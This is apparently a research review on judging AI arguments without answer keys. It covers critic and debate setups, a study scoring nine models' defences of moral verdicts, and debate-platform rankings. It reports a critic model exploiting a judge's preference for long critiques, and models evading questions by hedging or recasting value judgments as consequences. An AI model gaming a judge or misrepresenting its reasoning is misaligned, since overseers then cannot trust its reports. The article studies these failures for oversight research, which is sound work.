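Peak accuracy differed slightly, but with the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. This second result matters more, because without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long critiques. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues had to penalise critiques that exceeded a word limit of at most 150. They acknowledge that such a limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a real fault clearly.

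### Who should ask the questions?

In consultancy, the judge must work out what is missing, despite knowing the least about the material. The judge in the Pashkov case asked for evidence on the other side and still did not find the invoice. An opponent who had read the story could have pointed to the invoice, just as the rival model in the guideline case could produce the notice withdrawing the supplement.

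The second model has to look for faults. With the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues found that giving the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems did not help as much as giving it a critic. A single critique worked as well as a full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict with either one in 94% to 99% of cases.

Debate still depends on the judge's effort. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which even an attentive judge could not have known about.

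These results support having a critic that knows more than the judge search for flaws, and letting it agree when it finds none. The judge's own questions are more useful for making the critic's objection clear enough to check.

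## Scoring a model's defence when no answer key exists

In the experiments with judges, researchers knew the right answer and could count how often the judge missed it. But many disputed questions, such as whether a town should close a road to cars, have no agreed answer, so nobody can count how often a questioner accepts the wrong view. Henselmans and colleagues propose scoring how well a model defends its verdict, whatever that verdict is. Two models could disagree about what to do and both score highly, even if one appeals to consequences and the other to a duty.

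They take their standard from the philosopher Trudy Govier, who sets three conditions for a good argument. It must be reasonable to believe the premises (acceptability), the premises must bear on the conclusion (relevance), and together they must give enough reason to accept it (good grounds, or sufficiency). Grounds is the hardest condition to meet, because irrelevant premises can't give enough reason to accept the conclusion, and even acceptable, relevant premises can be too weak.

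### One dilemma through the four phases

The dilemmas come from MoralChoice, a collection of short moral scenarios. Henselmans and colleagues used only the highly ambiguous ones, because a verdict on an easy case needs little defence. They left out each scenario's two ready-made options, so a model could give any verdict, including a conditional one.

An invented dilemma shows how the procedure works. A pharmacist has one course of an antibiotic left, which she has promised to a family whose child has a mild infection. A second child then arrives with a serious infection, and the next delivery comes tomorrow.

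1. **Verdict.** The model says that the second child should get the medicine, because protecting the child in greater danger matters most. The researchers keep both the reasoning the model wrote before its verdict and the justification it gave the user. They run the remaining phases separately on each text.
2. **Scheme and questions.** A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main argumentation scheme in the text. It chooses from 13 schemes common in moral argument, with about 45 others in reserve. Here it would probably choose value-based practical reasoning, which supports an action because it serves a goal that the arguer's values favour. The judge then rewords the scheme's critical questions to fit the case without adding any facts.
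3. **Defence.** The model answers all the questions.
4. **Scoring.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently mark each answer on Govier's three criteria as not met, partly met or fully met.

The third and fourth phases might produce the following:

| Question | Answer | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Could she protect the second child and still keep her promise? | No, because a serious infection can get worse before tomorrow's delivery. | None |
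| Does the verdict conflict with another goal? | Yes, keeping promises is important too. | Grounds: the answer doesn't explain why the promise should give way |
| What happens to the first child? | The family's doctor has confirmed that a day's delay is safe. | Acceptability: the dilemma mentions no doctor |
| Can she carry out the decision? | She has worked at the pharmacy for twenty years. | Relevance, and therefore grounds |

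The judges also mark the defence as a whole on whether it describes the case faithfully, whether its parts support what they are meant to support, and whether it deals adequately with the questions taken together (global sufficiency). A defence fails if it gets the lowest mark on any criterion, and a person decides when the judges disagree about whether it failed. The judges also mark how stable the model's position was, but a low mark for stability doesn't count as a failure.

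### How the nine models did

Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 dilemmas. With two texts per dilemma and two judges per text, they collected 6,778 usable sets of marks, which they call cells. They had no marks for GPT-5.4's reasoning, because OpenAI returns it only in encrypted form.

| Model | Average score (0–1) | Stability of position (0–1) | Cells that failed | Different scheme before and after the verdict |
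|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.0% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.91 | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.91 | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.91 | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 0.72 | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 50.6% | 42.0% |

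Overall, 18.2% of cells failed, and Claude and Llama accounted for 67.8% of those failures. The other seven models failed in about 8% of their cells. Almost every failure concerned grounds or global sufficiency. The judges rarely found an answer irrelevant or a premise unacceptable.

The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time about whether a defence had failed. Most defences pass, so some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two judges who each failed 18.2% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. The disagreements were also concentrated in the models with the most failures. The judges disagreed on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's, but on less than 5% of any other model's.

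Llama's result is partly due to a technical fault. The model often left out the marker that separates its reasoning from its answer, so the software treated its whole first reply as reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues expect a corrected run to narrow the gap between Llama and the other models.

### Is qualifying a claim a fault?

Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but more tentative. Defences with low marks for grounds used words such as "might", "could" and "perhaps" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9 for the others.

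The models mostly weakened their claims and seldom contradicted themselves. Only 144 cells, or 2.1%, got the lowest mark for stability, meaning the model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument. Claude had the least stable positions, but it got that mark in only 9.3% of its cells. In 75%, it got the middle mark, for hedging or weakening its position.

In the pharmacist's case, a question about the promise might lead the model to say that the second child should get the medicine unless waiting would also endanger the first. This could be an improvement, if the question drew attention to something the model had overlooked, or a way to avoid defending the original claim. The marks do not distinguish between the two. In experiments on factual questions, researchers could identify capitulation because they knew the abandoned answer was right.

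Henselmans and colleagues leave stability out of the failure count because a change of position can be legitimate, but the same change can lower the mark for global sufficiency. All 144 defences with the lowest mark for stability also failed on sufficiency, and the two marks correlated at 0.49 across all cells. Each judge gave both marks, so a general impression of the defence may have influenced both and raised the correlation.

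They also think the models' behaviour looks more like evasion than principled concession, because the models narrowed their claims after questioning, usually without retracting anything. The evidence for this is thin. They searched for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection" and found none in 96.7% of defences, but they call this search inconclusive. A model can concede a point honestly without such phrases, for example by adding an exception that begins with "unless".

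Henselmans and colleagues argue more broadly that the test setting creates the problem. The models justified themselves to nobody in particular, so nobody could accept or reject a concession. In a real pharmacy, the first family could say whether waiting a day was acceptable, and a qualified verdict might settle the matter. They therefore recommend tests that give a model a role and involve the people affected by its decision.

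### Reasoning before the verdict and justification after it

In 3,182 paired comparisons across the eight models whose reasoning could be scored, defences of the reasoning scored higher than defences of the justification later written for a reader. This held for every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where there was no significant difference.

The advantage was small, at most 0.037 for any criterion on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning did better for every model and criterion, but the detailed results include exceptions. For example, Claude's individual answers scored slightly higher on acceptability when it was defending its justification.

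For each model, the judge identified different schemes in the two texts in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Value-based practical reasoning fell from about 72% of the texts written before the verdict to 67% of those written after it, while argument from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. Henselmans and colleagues call this "rhetorical recoding", in which the model presents a judgment about values as one about outcomes, which are easier to defend in a short text. Someone who read only the later texts would overestimate how often the models had reasoned from consequences.

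One model assigned all the scheme labels and had to choose a single main scheme even when a text contained several, so some of the mismatches may come from inconsistent labelling. Random errors would not explain why consequences became more common in the justifications, but a systematic tendency to label short texts differently might.

The comparison also gave the reasoning an advantage. Models usually can't see their earlier reasoning, so the software pasted it back into the conversation before asking questions about it. A model could therefore see both texts when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending its justification. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the result and suggest testing it by pasting in the justification in the same way.

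Two results count against the objection that reasoning did well because it was longer. For most models, the reasoning was 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification. GLM 5.1 had the longest reasoning relative to its justification, but its reasoning had the smallest advantage on the marks for the whole defence. Claude's reasoning was shorter than its justification and still did better.

For Claude and Gemini, the text scored as reasoning was the provider's summary, which may not match what the model wrote. The other six models also got higher average marks for their answers when defending their reasoning than when defending their justifications, so the finding doesn't depend on those summaries. When neither a model's reasoning nor a reliable summary of it is available, outsiders can question only the justification, which models defended less well in this study.

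### Judges that are also contestants

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the schemes, worded the questions and marked the answers. It was also one of the models tested, so it might have marked its own answers more harshly than the others. Henselmans and colleagues reply that when GPT-5.4 marked Claude's defences, it failed them on global sufficiency at almost the same rate. Bias therefore probably doesn't explain Claude's high failure rate, though the judges often disagreed about which of its defences had failed.

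GPT-5.4 was also both judge and contestant, and it had the highest average score and the lowest failure rate. The paper's discussion of limitations covers only Claude's double role. Claude and GPT-5.4 disagreed on whether a defence had failed for only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's defences, so favouring itself can't explain GPT-5.4's low failure rate. GPT-5.4 might still have raised its average by giving itself more top marks. Henselmans and colleagues suggest using at least four judges from unrelated model families.

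Adding more model judges would not necessarily catch mistakes that models share. A person reviewed only the cases where the two judges disagreed, so a defence containing an invented fact could pass if both judges missed it.

### From a good defence to good reasoning

Henselmans and colleagues ask whether models reach moral verdicts for relevant reasons or only produce text that looks like moral reasoning, which a 2026 *Nature* article by Haas and colleagues calls a facsimile. A simple facsimile might fail to defend its argument when someone questions the individual steps. The nine models did not fail in this way, and Henselmans and colleagues conclude that their results count against this strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, at least for these dilemmas.

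The results don't rule out a facsimile of reasoning that is good at answering questions. A lawyer can defend a position competently without having reached it for the reasons given in court, and a model might be able to do the same. The experiment could have tested for this by making each model defend the opposite verdict as well, but it didn't. If a model defended both verdicts equally well, its score would mainly measure skill in defending positions, not whether the stated reasons had led to the verdict.

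The preset questions make the defence easier to prepare, because they come from published lists and the judge chooses them all before the model answers any. In the pharmacist's case, asking which doctor approved the delay might immediately expose the approval as invented. But nobody can ask follow-up questions, so the judges have to notice for themselves that the dilemma mentions no doctor. The preset questions may also miss a flaw that is unusual for the scheme, and when a text fits none of the 13 main schemes, there may be no questions to use.

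Preset questions stop the judge from making up harder ones for a verdict it disagrees with. Henselmans and colleagues also found similar scores across the common schemes. Value-based practical reasoning has the most questions but was no harder to defend than the others.

The researchers acknowledge another gap between defending a verdict and reasoning well. In a separate study, they found that the same models didn't give coherent moral verdicts when acting as agents. A model may therefore defend a verdict well and then reach an incompatible one in a similar case. They propose a more modest use for the test, which is to filter out defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. Such defences are a poor basis for any verdict, but passing the test is only a minimum standard.

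### Winning a formal debate and convincing readers

Formal debate might offer another way to score arguments without an answer key. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a platform based on Prakken's dialogue game. Software classified each sentence as a move, such as a claim or a challenge, and updated the speaker's commitment store.

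The platform hosted 192 debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Some systems were a single model, and others used several cooperating agents, with or without a database of earlier political arguments. Only 12 debates were between two people, and 36 were between a person and a model.

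Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters by the results of the debates. They also made a separate ranking, for which 3,234 people read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

| Debater | Rank by readers' choices | Rank by debate results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, several agents with a database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, several agents with a database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
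| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

The nine model systems took the top nine places in the readers' ranking. In the ranking by results, a student came first and five of the top ten were students. The two rankings put about 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with about half for unrelated rankings.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models were better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically. But their ranking by debate results is a poor measure of how logically they argued. A debater lost only by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own, and each model decided for itself whether it had done so. If neither happened, the debate ended in a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person took part. The platform therefore didn't use Prakken's running verdict, which counts unanswered challenges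 against a player.

Under these rules, an agreeable model could lose despite having the better argument, and a debater who never conceded couldn't lose. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how willing they are to concede, and suggest comparing their results with those of a neutral adjudicator. They used one topic and did no significance tests. Mistral Medium on its own, which had the second-best results, never debated a person.

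### Sustaining a debate and assessing one

A neutral model might not be a reliable judge either. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) first tested whether models could sustain a debate and then whether they could assess its arguments. They collected 51 debates: ten between a person and ChatGPT, 28 between a person and GPT-4 Turbo under formal rules, and 13 between two models under the same rules.

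The rules came from DE, a dialogue game for education that adapts Mackenzie's. At first, GPT-4 Turbo made a poor opponent because it sometimes challenged every statement the user made, and the rules didn't handle concessions well. de Wynter and Yuan limited its questions and told it when to concede. Participants then rated their satisfaction with these debates at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT without the rules. Some said the follow-up questions made them reconsider why they held their views.

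For the second part, five professional annotators and four models extracted the arguments from the transcripts and labelled them. Among other things, they judged whether the speaker had given reasons, whether the reasons were relevant, and whether the reasons made the conclusion more likely. The last two criteria resemble Govier's conditions of relevance and grounds.

The annotators agreed closely about the arguments, with a weighted kappa of 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. GPT-4o did best, reaching 0.6 on whether reasons were relevant and whether they were consistent. The models often labelled an argument as having no supporting reasons when the annotators had found some.

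The models were also less consistent than the annotators in choosing a winner. Annotators chose the player they had given the most points 73% of the time, while the models did so 55% of the time on average. But the annotators did not agree well with each other about winners either, with a kappa of only 0.41.

de Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can argue persuasively without understanding the debate. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that these models were unreliable at labelling arguments. The models that labelled the transcripts were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, not the models that had debated, and nobody asked the debaters to explain their own arguments. A person can also make a good argument without being able to label its parts.

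The result still matters for the defence scores because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to make similar judgments, though they are newer and may judge better. Henselmans and colleagues show that the two models usually agreed about failures, but not that a panel of people would have given the same marks.

### Counting the questions an argument answers

Chang and Chang propose a simpler measure, critical-question coverage, as part of TRACE, their format for recording machine reasoning. Coverage is the number of critical questions answered in an argument divided by the number that apply to it.

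In one of their examples, someone argues that schools should pay for music programmes as a way to improve maths results, because pupils who have music lessons do better in maths tests. This argument moves from a correlation to a cause, and then from a benefit to a recommended action. Chang and Chang ask five questions about these steps:

- Could something else, such as family income, explain both the lessons and the scores?
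- Are students who are already good at maths more likely to take music lessons?
- Would scores rise if schools provided the lessons?
- Would something else, such as maths tutoring, raise scores at a lower cost?
- What side effects would there be, and what else would schools have to give up?

The author answers none of them, so the argument's coverage is 0%. Adding the cost of tutoring and a comparison of students with similar family incomes would raise coverage to 40%.

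Coverage shows whether an argument addresses a question, but not how well. TRACE has separate scores for evidence and for other aspects of the argument. Where a formal test exists, TRACE uses it in place of a critical question. For example, methods from causal inference can determine whether the available data could show that music lessons raise scores.

The measure is better suited to arguments written before any questioning. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, the model was told to answer every question, so even a weak defence would have coverage close to 100%. The denominator also depends on identifying the right scheme. If a model overlooks the causal step in the music argument, the first three questions are left out of the denominator, and adding the missing answers to the other two is enough to raise coverage.

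Chang and Chang have not tested whether coverage predicts good arguments or whether TRACE improves decisions. They describe a benchmark but leave running it to future work, and the numbers in their flood rescue example are invented for illustration. They also say what would count against the design. For instance, their eight-stage procedure for writing a record would be unjustified if a single call to a model produced equally good records at a similar cost.

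They also propose a check that needs no answer key. A researcher removes the evidence that supposedly decided a verdict and sees whether the verdict changes, then rewords the argument without changing the evidence and sees whether the verdict stays the same. In the pharmacist's case, a researcher could make both infections equally mild. If the model still gave the medicine to the second child, the difference in danger probably had not decided its verdict, however well it had defended that reason.
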